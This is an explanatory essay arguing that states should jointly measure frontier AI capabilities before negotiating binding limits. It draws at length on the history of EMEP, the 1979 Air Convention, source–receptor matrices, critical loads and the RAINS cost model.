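# Shared scientific monitoring as the foundation for an international AI risk regime

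## What does it mean to measure AI risk together before agreeing binding rules?

Under the proposal for shared scientific monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI), a group of states would first fund a common body that tests AI systems by agreed methods, repeats the tests as new systems appear and publishes the results. Members would have to contribute money and staff, and probably some access to the systems their companies build, but they would not have to limit AI in any way. After a few rounds of testing, they would use the shared results to negotiate binding limits.

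The main precedent is EMEP, a joint programme to monitor and model air pollution. European states began it in 1977, two years before they signed a treaty on the subject and eight years before the first protocol that bound them to cut emissions. It is hard to tell how much the measurements contributed to the cuts.

The closest governments have come to measuring AI risk together is probably the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. But the same signatories also pledged to comply with the safety standards of national authorities,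 so the declaration combines measurement with rules, while the measurement-first proposal would start with measurement and leave rules for later.

### What the body would test

The systems in question are frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. In November 2023, 28 governments, including China's, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It uses much the same definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, so a measuring body would have to keep updating its list.

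The basic instrument of shared monitoring would be the capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. For instance, testers might record how far a model gets, and with how much help, when it tries to break into a practice computer network. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such tests can replace speculation with independent evidence on whether a particular model would make malicious actors more capable, for example with biological or cyber weapons.

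Governments already do some of this. At the 2023 summit, they and the leading companies agreed on a plan to test frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Several states have since founded AI safety or security institutes, which are public bodies that run tests and study the risks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links them, and its mission statement lists joint testing exercises among its aims. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

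### Assessment, monitoring, verification, enforcement

An "IPCC for AI" and an "IAEA for AI" would do quite different things, so it helps to consider their functions separately.

In a scientific assessment, experts review existing research and make no new measurements. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, scientists write a report on the published literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) notes that this process typically takes five to seven years.

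In shared monitoring, several states jointly fund repeated measurements, made by agreed methods, and all use the resulting data. EMEP's scientists, for example, collect emission data, measure the quality of air and rain, and model where pollutants travel and come down (World Economic Forum 2020). Without agreed methods, nobody could usefully compare a Norwegian figure with a Polish one.

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping a commitment it has already made. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Enforcement means imposing consequences on a state that breaks its commitment. The IAEA has little power to do this itself, but it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, as it did on Iran in 2006.

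The measurement-first proposal centres on monitoring. It also needs some assessment, because test results usually need interpreting. It leaves out verification and enforcement until states have agreed binding rules. A body that only monitors cannot catch its members cheating, because they have not agreed to any limits. This is much of its appeal to cautious governments. But governments that want no limits could still be suspicious of it, because the tests it uses to measure models could later be used to check compliance with limits.

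The research literature has tended not to treat monitoring as separate from assessment and verification. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform. One is building consensus on risks, and another is monitoring compliance through audits, evaluations and licences under international standards. Neither this list nor *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review that sorts 49 proposals into seven models, has a separate category for repeated measurement that isn't tied to a commitment. The review does identify the World Meteorological Organization, which tracks weather and climate and shares the data, as a promising example that AI researchers had neglected, but it classifies the organization under consensus-building.

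Politicians also group these functions together. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September, a group of national leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which an agreed response is due. These thresholds depend on measurements that all the states accept, and the measurement-first proposal would establish those measurements before the other functions.

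### Framework conventions and protocols

The air pollution precedent also offers a legal model, the framework convention. This is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures but leaves specific limits and other duties to later agreements, called protocols. Each state decides separately whether to join each protocol. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, or Air Convention, works this way. UN Today reports that thirty-two states from both sides of the Iron Curtain signed it. The parties have since added eight protocols, according to the European Commission's *International cooperation*.

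According to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, such a convention normally states its objectives and gives the parties broad duties, for example to develop policies against the problem. These duties are binding even while they are vague. The convention also sets up the bodies that keep negotiations going, usually a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat.

A state may accept the convention but refuse a protocol because a vague duty demands little, and a government can often meet it with policies it would have adopted anyway. Joining can also give a state a say in later rules, since most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention. A government that is unsure how dangerous frontier models are may not know yet whether a limit would suit it, but it can accept a duty to study them and put off the question of a ceiling until it has seen some results.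 Villalobos and Maas similarly argue that uncertainty about AI capabilities is a reason to leave specific rules to protocols, which can then draw on better science.

The obvious drawback is delay. The UN climate convention took effect eleven years before its Kyoto Protocol, and the biodiversity convention ten years before its Cartagena Protocol. The ozone treaties, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, took effect only four months apart. Villalobos and Maas also warn that some governments will treat a vague minimum as the most that anyone can ask of them.

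Measuring first is a different choice from signing a framework convention first, though the two work well together. EMEP began without a convention, and states could sign an AI convention without measuring anything.

### The argument for measuring first

Pouget and Dennis led their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, after an expert workshop it held with Oxford researchers. Pouget and colleagues call a shared, science-based picture of reality "an important first step toward collective action". They write that such understanding has been a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee cooperation. They recommend a broad UN report that member states help to write and a separate annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists. Both would be assessments, and the plan includes no new measurement.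 They do identify the gap that a monitoring body would fill: in 2024, nobody was systematically collecting or publishing information on what current systems could do.

Others have come closer to asking for the measurements themselves. Maas and Villalobos cite an earlier proposal by Kemp and others for an intergovernmental panel that would measure, track and forecast progress in AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls international scientific consensus an important first step and compares policymakers' lack of verified measurements to regulating road safety without crash tests. Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, wants to link the government institutes with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains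 a plan for countries to jointly develop testing platforms, benchmark datasets and risk assessment tools for national regulators to use. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 staff at several AI companies called for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The proposals for an AI framework convention give only qualified support to measuring risk before agreeing binding rules. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose a broad convention with separate protocols, but they want the protocol on AI safety as soon as possible because dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. It would sort AI systems into four tiers of risk, from those that need no coordinated rules to those that nobody may build. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid that is vague where states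 disagree and strict where they already agree, with an institution able to verify compliance immediately. Both groups accept the two-step legal form, but not a long wait between the steps.

No single paper among these contains the whole measurement-first argument, but it is easy enough to assemble:

1. States disagree about the facts, that is, about what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, and this disagreement helps to block agreement on limits.
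2. Shared data narrows the disagreement.
3. Producing the data together builds trust between governments, and skill in the ones that had little.
4. Narrower disagreement, and the trust and skill, make binding limits easier to agree.

These premises support measuring AI risk together, but they do not by themselves show that measuring should come before binding limits. That conclusion also requires that an attempt at limits now would fail or would frighten states away from the measuring, and that the delay is worth it. Much of the disagreement with proposals that favor a different order is about these added claims.

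### Where the objections land

The objection that AI is too secret challenges both premises 2 and 3. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the crucial data is proprietary, and companies guard it closely for competitive reasons. Governments also have military reasons for secrecy. If the important results stay secret, there will be little shared data to narrow disagreements, and joint work will be limited to harmless topics. EMEP is an ambiguous precedent. It was the first concrete collaboration between the communist and capitalist blocs after the Helsinki Accords of 1975, but Rothschild (2016) finds in a history of EMEP that worries about national security and sharing data with the enemy shaped it.

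Other critics dispute premise 2 because they doubt that AI risk can be measured at all. It is not obvious that "danger" is a quantity in the way that sulphur in rain is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a criticism in the literature that diffuse and rapidly changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Timing is also a problem, because tests can only be run on models that exist, and much of the disagreement is about models that do not. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, scientists understand the risks of the present generation of models fairly well, but those of future generations less well. Maas and Villalobos suspect that without decisive evidence, a consensus-building body might even stir up disputes among researchers.

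Another objection is that premise 1 misidentifies the obstacle, which is political will. On this view, governments hold back because their interests conflict, and they would still hold back if they agreed about every test result. Premise 4 would then fail too. There is evidence for this view. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the September call. France signed the Paris declaration seven weeks later, but neither the United States nor China was among the six governments that signed it. A supporter can answer that a state unwilling to accept limits might still accept measurements, which is the reason for separating the two.

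Critics who say the sequence is too slow can accept premises 1 to 3. Their objection concerns premise 4, which assumes, without saying so, that the limits will arrive while they are still worth having. This worry leads some people to start with a drafted treaty, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), or with an international body to enforce safety standards, which about 400 researchers demanded in October, Reuters (2026) reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wants quick action. On 23 November he asked member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by next year, The Brussels Times (2026) reported. The states that founded EMEP took eight years to get from their first joint measurements to their first agreed cuts.

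## How did European states come to measure air pollution together?

Those eight years start with EMEP in 1977. By then Swedish scientists had been analysing rain for thirty years, at first to help farmers, and eleven Western countries had already tested most of EMEP's methods together.

### From farm research to acid rain

In 1947 the soil scientist Hans Egnér set up a network of stations in Sweden to find out how much substances in rain help fertilise crops. Egnér, the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby and the hydrologist Erik Eriksson extended it to other European countries from 1954, as Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019) recount in *Acid rain and air pollution*. Meteorologists at the University of Stockholm coordinated the network, which grew to nearly a hundred stations. Hov and Grennfelt (2025) report in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* that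 in 1956 Rossby advised a colleague to turn from weather forecasting to studying how long trace substances, including pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, stay in the air.

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid and sulphate in the atmosphere. The stations recorded both acidity and sulphate in rain, and *A chronology of global air quality* notes that both rose steadily through the 1950s and 1960s.

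The chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852, and between 1955 and 1963 Eville Gorham and colleagues worked out much of what it does to lakes and soils, but hardly anyone took notice. The Swedish scientist Svante Odén could draw on more than a decade of newer rain measurements from across Europe, along with data from a network he had set up in 1961 to monitor Scandinavian lakes and rivers. In October 1967 he published an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* titled "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". He wrote that rain and surface water had become much more acidic within ten years, and he linked the change to Europe's growing emissions of sulphur dioxide. A full scientific report followed in 1968. Much of the Swedish reaction was critical, with some reason, since scientists still understood little of the chemistry and physics involved.

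### The doubters at the OECD

Within weeks the Swedish government took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly Western industrial countries, which showed no political interest. Göran Persson, the Swedish delegate to its air pollution committee, also made little progress at first. Most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that could be solved with taller chimneys, which clean the air nearby by sending the gas further away. According to Grennfelt and colleagues, Persson was close to losing the argument when he brought up the radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests, which had drifted from one continent to another. The committee then agreed that acid rain might be worth investigating.

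Fallout showed that long-range transport was possible, but not how much sulphur was crossing which border. Sweden tried to answer part of that question alone, in a case study for the 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm. The study gave a first estimate of how much of the sulphur falling on Sweden came from abroad. It also forecast that half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within fifty years if emissions kept growing as they had. But Sweden was an interested party, and other governments had less reason to trust a Swedish estimate than one they had helped to produce.

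The OECD's joint project began measuring air pollution in July 1972, with eleven countries taking part. Nordforsk, a Nordic research organisation, had planned it, and the new Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) coordinated it. NILU's director, Brynjulf Ottar, had previously led research at Norway's defence research institute on how war gases disperse.

*Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (Di Primio, 1996) describes how the project worked. The participating countries surveyed their emissions and ran ground stations that sampled air and rain, while aircraft sampled the air higher up. NILU built computer models that combined the emissions with weather data to calculate where the sulphur should have gone, then compared the results with the stations' measurements. By September 1973, the first results showed that distant sources contributed a good deal to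 acid rain. A second phase, which ran until March 1975, produced enough data for a first estimate of the amounts.

The final report, published in 1977, concluded that "sulphur compounds do travel long distances in the atmosphere" and that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected the air in every European country. About a fifth of the pollution left the area. Some governments still doubted the size of the flows, but most now accepted that the problem needed cooperation across borders.

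### Including the East

Eleven Western countries could not settle the matter among themselves, because the wind also carried sulphur to and from the communist countries. The introduction to *Clearing the Air* (2004, edited by Sliggers and Kakebeeke), a UN volume in which officials and scientists recall their part in the Air Convention, describes this as one of the lessons of the OECD study. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) was the obvious place for a wider programme because it had members from both blocs. The network that Rothschild traces to a Norwegian proposal started there in 1977, with cooperation from the World Meteorological Organization and money from the UN Environment Programme. Its stations began sampling that October.

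The Soviet Union had a material reason to take part, as well as diplomatic ones. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who later chaired the convention's governing body, recalls in the same volume that a preliminary study by a Soviet institute found that several times more acid pollution reached the European part of the country from abroad than Soviet sources sent west. The institute estimated the damage to farming at more than $150 million a year.

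EMEP's funding was voluntary at first. The 1979 convention provided for monitoring, as Byrne (2015) notes in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, and made EMEP part of the treaty system. The convention's first protocol, adopted in September 1984, obliges each party to pay a yearly contribution to a budget that EMEP's steering body prepares and the convention's governing body approves. It took effect in January 1988, so for EMEP's first ten years no treaty required states to fund it. By May 1995 the protocol had 35 parties. Grennfelt and colleagues call this funding fundamental to EMEP's development.

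The protocol pays for the shared centres, while each country collects its own data and maintains its own stations. Keeping most of the equipment and staff under national control probably made the scheme easier to accept.

### How EMEP works

The network had 46 stations in 14 countries in its first phase, from 1978 to 1980, and 87 in 24 countries by 1985. Grennfelt and colleagues now list about 350 sites. The early stations measured sulphur compounds in air and rain, and the acidity of the rain. The network later began measuring nitrogen compounds, ozone, heavy metals and other substances. Most samples cover a single day, so that scientists can match them to that day's weather.

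A monitoring station should represent the air of a whole region, which it can't do if it is near a source of pollution such as a power plant. When EMEP's experts inspected 25 stations, they found four that were possibly too close to a source of pollution or too high up. In the early 1990s, stations were fairly dense in western and central Europe but sparse in the east and south. By the end of 1993, fewer than 30 of the roughly 100 stations were running the full programme.

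Countries joined the network with the instruments they already had, and many kept them. EMEP issued a manual of recommended methods in 1977 and updated it regularly, but most laboratories didn't use either those methods or other well-established ones until about 1990. Because their equipment differed, the network depended on intercalibration, in which several laboratories measure the same sample to compare their results.

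Di Primio reports that NILU, which houses EMEP's chemical centre, sent each laboratory portions of the same samples every year and compared the results. Some of the samples were synthetic. The average was always close to the expected value, and individual results mostly scattered around it by 5 to 10%, apart from one or two outliers per round. In the last two rounds that di Primio reviewed, six laboratories produced more than 70% of the outliers, so the centre knew which laboratories to check. Collecting the samples turned out to be harder than analysing them. In a trial at a West German station in 1985 and 1986, different sampling systems run side by side gave results up to 20% apart. However, different laboratories had analysed the samples, so it was hard to tell whether the difference came from the sampling or the analysis.

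The centre can also catch some errors without a second laboratory. Rainwater is electrically neutral, so the positive and negative ions in a sample should balance. If they do not, a measurement is probably wrong.

Hardly anyone measures emissions directly. A government estimates them by multiplying an activity, such as the tonnes of coal its power stations burn, by an emission factor, such as the sulphur dioxide that each tonne gives off. It then reports the total to EMEP. For years countries used different methods, and EMEP's centres stored the figures and in principle accepted them as reported. Of the 20 European parties to the 1985 sulphur protocol, only ten had reported a figure for every year from 1980 to 1993, and EMEP's modellers had to fill the gaps with estimates. Governments also revised old figures, sometimes heavily. In 1991 the convention set up a task force to improve the inventories,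 and it has since published a common guidebook. Even so, di Primio puts the uncertainty in the reported emissions at at least 10% either way.

The stations offer a rough check on these reports. Between 1979 and 1988, sulphur dioxide in the air fell by at least 20 to 40% in Britain and France, and by 10 to 40% in southern Scandinavia. The reductions appeared where model runs indicated that lower emissions should have had an effect. This makes it unlikely that governments had invented their cuts, but given the errors in both sets of numbers, the comparison could hardly expose a country that had understated its emissions by a few per cent. Di Primio concludes that EMEP's data were necessary but not sufficient for verifying compliance, partly because the centres, despite their international standing, were national laboratories with no independent means of surveillance.

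Two modelling centres have connected the emissions to the measurements. One is at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo. The other was at the Institute for Applied Geophysics in Moscow. Hov and Grennfelt say the choice was meant to balance East and West.

Four times a day, for each of more than a thousand points on the map, the Oslo model of the early 1990s traced the arriving air back over the previous 96 hours. It then calculated how much pollution the air had picked up from the emissions below it and how much it had lost on the way. The Moscow model instead followed the plume forwards from each square of the emissions map. The two models gave slightly different totals for European sulphur, and EMEP regarded both as reasonable. Getting similar answers from centres in rival blocs must have helped people to believe the results, though both models followed the same basic principles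 and could have shared some errors. Comparison with station measurements is a better test, and the modelled yearly averages agreed reasonably well with the measured ones, increasingly so as the models improved.

EMEP reports that it has since shrunk the squares on its map from 150 kilometres across to 50, and that the western centre's model code has been open to everyone since 2008. The western centre now models acidifying pollutants, ozone and fine particles, while the eastern centre models heavy metals and long-lived organic pollutants. The eastern centre stayed in Moscow for three decades after the Cold War, but moved to Ljubljana in Slovenia because of the Western economic boycott of Russia after 2022.

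### Who pollutes whom

The best-known product of this work is the source–receptor matrix, a table of how much of each country's emissions falls on each other country. The OECD project's scientists already had such tables, which people called blame matrices. Measurements alone cannot produce one, because they can show that there is sulphur in the rain but not which country emitted it. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* explains that the matrix combines emission inventories, modelling and measurements.

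In a made-up example, country A emits 100 units of sulphur a year, of which 60% falls at home and 25% on country B. Country B emits 40 units, of which 50% falls at home and 10% on country A. The rest of both countries' sulphur falls on the sea or on other countries.

| | Falls on A | Falls on B | Falls elsewhere | Total emitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted by A | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Emitted by B | 4 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
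| Total | 64 | 45 | 31 | 140 |

Each row shows where a country's pollution goes, and each column shows where the pollution that falls on a country comes from. B receives 45 units, and 25 of them, or 56%, come from A. If A halved its emissions, B would receive 12.5 units less, a fall of 28%. If B halved its own emissions, it would receive 10 units less, a fall of 22%. Even if B eliminated its own emissions, it would still receive 25 units from A. A depends much less on B. It produces 60 of the 64 units that fall on it, so if B halved its emissions, A would receive only 3% less.

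Even with the matrix, the two governments could disagree about who should cut emissions. Halving emissions would mean a cut of 50 units for A but only 20 for B. Each unit that B cuts reduces its own deposition (the amount that comes down on it) by half a unit, while each unit that A cuts reduces B's deposition by only a quarter of a unit. But a unit cut in A also reduces A's own deposition by 0.6 units, so it lowers the two countries' combined deposition by 0.85 units, compared with 0.6 for a unit cut in B. Each government could find a figure to support its case, but both would be arguing from the same table, and A could no longer claim that B's acid rain came only from B's own emissions.

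The example assumes that deposition falls in exact proportion to emissions. This is only roughly true, because how quickly sulphur dioxide turns into sulphate depends on other substances in the air. The shares also vary from year to year with the weather.

Sweden emitted about 500,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, but 70 to 80% of the acids that fell on it came from pollution emitted elsewhere, according to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. The article names nine countries as substantial contributors, among them Britain, both Germanys, Poland and the Soviet Union.

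### What the Soviet Union kept secret

To calculate such a matrix, modellers need to know roughly where in a country emissions occur, because a chimney near the border sends more pollution abroad than one a thousand kilometres inland. EMEP therefore asked states to report their emissions for each square of its map. The Soviet Union was willing to report its national total but refused to break it down by square. Sulphur comes from power stations, smelters and factories, so the breakdown would have shown roughly where Soviet industry was, which the government treated as a military secret.

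Sokolovsky describes this episode and its solution in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's volume. Soviet specialists had their own model of how the wind carries pollutants, which they had tested on fallout from nuclear weapons tests. They offered to run it on the secret data in Moscow and share only the results, which would show how much pollution from Soviet sources crossed each stretch of the country's western border. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts discussed the offer in Oslo and concluded that the eastern and western centres would produce comparable results. The Moscow centre made the same calculations for the Soviet Union's allies until 1991. After that, Sokolovsky writes, the end of the Cold War removed the need.

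This account is one participant's memory, twenty-five years on, in a book that celebrates the convention, but the treaty text supports it. According to di Primio's summary of Article 8, the parties exchange data either on emissions from grid squares of an agreed size or on the fluxes of pollutants across national borders. The second option is the Soviet exemption, and the phrase "or their transboundary fluxes" reappears in the first three protocols on emissions.

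The workaround succeeded partly because western modellers could calculate what Soviet sulphur did to Finland or Poland without knowing where the smelters were. They needed to know how much sulphur crossed the border and where. But without the missing data, nobody outside could have checked the Moscow centre's inputs if it had understated the flow. Stations downwind gave some protection. EMEP's scientists sort measurements by the direction the air came from, and a low Soviet figure would have been hard to reconcile with a station that kept recording dirty air from the east. But there were few stations in that part of Europe, and the method gives only a rough indication of the source.

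Di Primio found that other parties also submitted gridded data late or not at all, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so secrecy was not the only reason for blank squares.

### Forests and lakes on a smaller budget

EMEP measures pollutants in the air and those deposited from it. Separate programmes study the effects of these pollutants, including whether they kill fish or trees, and report to a Working Group on Effects that the parties established in 1980 (UNECE, 2019). The programmes on forests, on lakes and rivers, and on building materials date from 1985, and others followed in 1987. The forest programme has about 5,000 sites, 500 of which are studied more closely. The programme on lakes and rivers has about 250, where scientists record the chemistry of the water and its fish, insects and algae.

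The effects programmes began under the same convention and had many of the same member states, but the 1984 protocol gave them no funding. Individual countries volunteered to lead them, for instance Germany for forests and Norway for waters. Grennfelt and colleagues think that sharing responsibility in this way helped a great deal in establishing the networks. They also report that, without stable funding like EMEP's, the programmes have lacked a common source of easily accessible data and adequate resources for standardising and intercalibrating their methods.

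They do have written methods. FICAP, a forum led by Britain and Sweden that shares the convention's experience with other regions, lists a detailed manual for the forest programme and another for the programme that studies whole ecosystems. But they have lacked steady funding for the routine central work that NILU does for EMEP, such as sending out test samples and following up odd results.

Money is probably only part of the explanation, because the effects of pollution are also harder to measure than sulphur. A laboratory can prepare samples with a known amount of sulphate and send them to other laboratories to check their measurements, but there is no equivalent reference sample for a dying tree. Surveys in the 1980s found trees with thinning crowns across much of Europe, and scientists struggled to establish whether acid rain was the only cause, or a cause at all.

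## How did the measurements enter the negotiations over emission cuts?

EMEP's stations had been sampling for two years when ministers met in Geneva in November 1979 to sign the Air Convention, but the treaty contains no emission limits. According to Byrne, polluting states, including Britain and West Germany, firmly opposed targets for sulphur dioxide, and the other states accepted a vague text to keep them in the treaty. Twenty years later, the parties were negotiating national ceilings for four pollutants, starting from the output of a computer model that used EMEP's results.

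### A treaty without numbers

The parties promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution, according to the convention text in UNECE's *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2015). They also agreed to exchange data on emissions and on the damage done by foreign pollution, to keep EMEP going, and to consult any neighbour that asks about pollution crossing its border. The convention has no rule on state liability, according to a footnote to the clause on damage. This probably mattered to countries whose sulphur emissions drifted abroad, since their neighbours could otherwise have used a table of who pollutes whom to claim compensation.

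The convention took effect in March 1983, after 24 ratifications. That June its governing body, the Executive Body, recognised that sulphur emissions had to fall by the mid-1990s and chose 1980 as the base year, but it did not set the size of the cut.

### The 30% Club

Sweden and some other states found this too slow. In 1984 they pledged to cut their own sulphur emissions by 30%, and this "30% Club" used the pledge to shame governments that did not join.

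By then West Germany was changing sides. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich had warned, based on long-running experiments in the Solling area, that sulphur deposition was altering forest soils and releasing aluminium in them. Newspapers published many photographs of dying trees. Grennfelt and colleagues think the alarms were often exaggerated but changed many attitudes throughout Europe. *Acid Lessons?* (Wettestad, 1996) describes Germany as gradually becoming a "pusher" in the negotiations, while Britain remained a "laggard".

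The club's figure became a treaty obligation in July 1985. Under the Helsinki Protocol, each party had to cut its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. EMEP's measurements had helped to establish that the problem was shared, but nobody could have derived a uniform 30% from them, because a flat rate ignores where the sulphur lands and how much harm it does there. The protocol instead gave EMEP a follow-up role. Governments would report their emissions every year, and EMEP would calculate how much sulphur had crossed each border and where it had landed.

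Poland, Spain, Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia stayed out of the protocol. The British government gave its reasons in a written answer to Parliament four days before the signing (Hansard, 1985). Britain was aiming for a 30% cut by the end of the 1990s, which would put its emissions 47% below their 1970 peak. This implies that emissions had already fallen by about 24% before 1980, and the protocol gave no credit for that. The government also thought it wrong to commit to the investment needed to guarantee the cut by 1993. It therefore objected to the base year and the cost, but did not dispute EMEP's data.

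Wettestad writes that research up to the mid-1990s had found national interests to be a powerful predictor of negotiating positions. Britain was a net exporter of pollution, and more accurate data could even have hardened its position by making it clearer that other countries would get much of the benefit of British spending on cuts.

Shaming also worked less well for nitrogen oxides than it had for sulphur. The 1988 Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, which come largely from traffic and power stations, only required parties to bring their emissions back to the 1987 level by the end of 1994. Twelve states signed a separate declaration promising a 30% cut, but only three had achieved it by 1998. Byrne suggests this was because campaign groups were the main force behind the nitrogen declaration, whereas governments had led the one on sulphur.

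The Sofia Protocol changed the method for the next round of negotiations. Its parties agreed to begin talks on further cuts within six months of its taking effect, and to take critical loads into account in those talks.

### What a critical load is

A critical load is the level of pollutant deposition below which an ecosystem suffers no significant harm, according to present knowledge. Experts began discussing the idea in 1982. Jan Nilsson, the Swedish expert who did most to promote it, said that industry and negotiators had been asking for a sounder basis for emission cuts.

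Harm to a forest is hard to measure, so scientists use a chemical indicator in place of the biological damage. Acid deposition releases aluminium from soils, and dissolved aluminium is toxic to fish and tree roots. The usual indicator for lakes is the water's acid neutralising capacity, which is how much more acid it can absorb before it turns acidic. The usual indicator for forests is the ratio of aluminium to calcium in the soil water.

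To calculate a critical load, scientists choose an organism to protect, such as trout. They find the value of the indicator at which trout begin to suffer, then work out how much deposition a lake could receive, year after year, without passing that value. The critical load depends heavily on the ground, because limestone neutralises acid readily and granite hardly does. The same rain can therefore be harmless in one region and kill the fish in another.

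A critical load is a scientific estimate that depends on some political choices about which organisms matter and how much harm counts as significant. The link between the chemical indicator and the damage is also uncertain, more so for trees than for fish.

Many people, including scientists, were sceptical of critical loads at first. The Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, held a series of workshops for leading scientists and policymakers. Grennfelt and colleagues report that opinion shifted in favour of the concept after a couple of workshops. It probably helped that the officials who would later have to use the concept in negotiations had helped shape it. In 1988 the Executive Body decided to base the next talks on sulphur and nitrogen on critical loads, and asked every party to map its own. The Netherlands prepared the mapping manuals and set up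 a network of national experts.

National mapping built up expertise in each country and meant that each government would argue from its own map. It also left room for national preferences. The *Chairs report* (2025) of the convention's Task Force on Integrated Assessment Modelling (TFIAM) describes a recent case. Twelve national centres submitted critical loads for nitrogen that were not comparable because the centres had made different choices. The resulting map was generally more permissive than the strictest version of a harmonised one, except in Norway. The task force wants negotiators to use the harmonised map when they set targets.

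### How the model divides up the cuts

Laying a map of critical loads over a map of deposition shows where there is too much acid, but not which countries should cut their emissions. The sulphur in a Norwegian lake may come from several countries, and removing a tonne costs more in some than in others.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, where scientists from East and West worked together, built a model for this problem in the 1980s. RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation, combines four kinds of data:

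- each country's emissions, now and as projected
- the source–receptor matrix
- the critical loads
- the cost of the control measures still open to each country

Negotiators choose an environmental target, and the model searches for the set of national cuts that meets it at the lowest total cost.

Two made-up countries, A and B, illustrate the search. B receives 45 units of sulphur a year, 25 from A and 20 from its own chimneys. Suppose B's critical load is 30, so it has an excess of 15. A receives 64 units, but its soils can take 70, so it has no excess. The two governments agree to cut B's excess by 60%, or 9 units, which means reducing its deposition from 45 to 36.

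As before, each unit that A cuts spares B 0.25 units, and each unit that B cuts spares it 0.5. Sparing B the required 9 units would therefore take 36 units of cuts by A alone or 18 by B alone. In this example, a unit of cuts costs 1 in A and 3 in B. If A cuts *a* units and B cuts *b*, the model minimizes *a* + 3*b* while keeping 0.25*a* + 0.5*b* at 9 or more.

| Plan | Cut in A | Cut in B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
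|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cuts alone | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| B cuts alone | 0 | 18 | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Both cut 20% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 44 |

All three plans protect B equally well. A flat percentage cut, as in the 1985 protocol, costs 8 more than the cheapest plan, but the cheapest plan puts the entire burden on A, which has no excess. A's government would presumably prefer the flat rate, and B's the model's plan.

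B could solve this by paying A. Even if B covered A's whole bill of 36, it would still save 18 compared with acting alone. But the Air Convention has no fund for such transfers, and the modellers leave them out of their calculations.

The answer also depends on the cost data. Reducing B's deposition by one unit costs 4 through cuts in A and 6 through cuts in B. If cuts in A cost more than 1.5 per unit instead of 1, cutting in B would be cheaper. Since governments supply much of the input data, each has a reason to check the others' figures, and perhaps to slightly distort its own. In reality, the cost per unit rises as a country uses up its cheap measures, so the real model spreads the cuts over many countries.

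### The 1994 protocol and its exceptions

The second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994, set national emission ceilings as a first step towards its long-term aim of bringing deposition below the critical loads as far as possible without excessive cost. A British minister had told Parliament the year before that countries' cuts would differ "according to the relative impact of their emissions" (Hansard, 1993). Germany promised to cut by 87% and Greece by 4%, according to Patt, in *Transboundary air pollution*.

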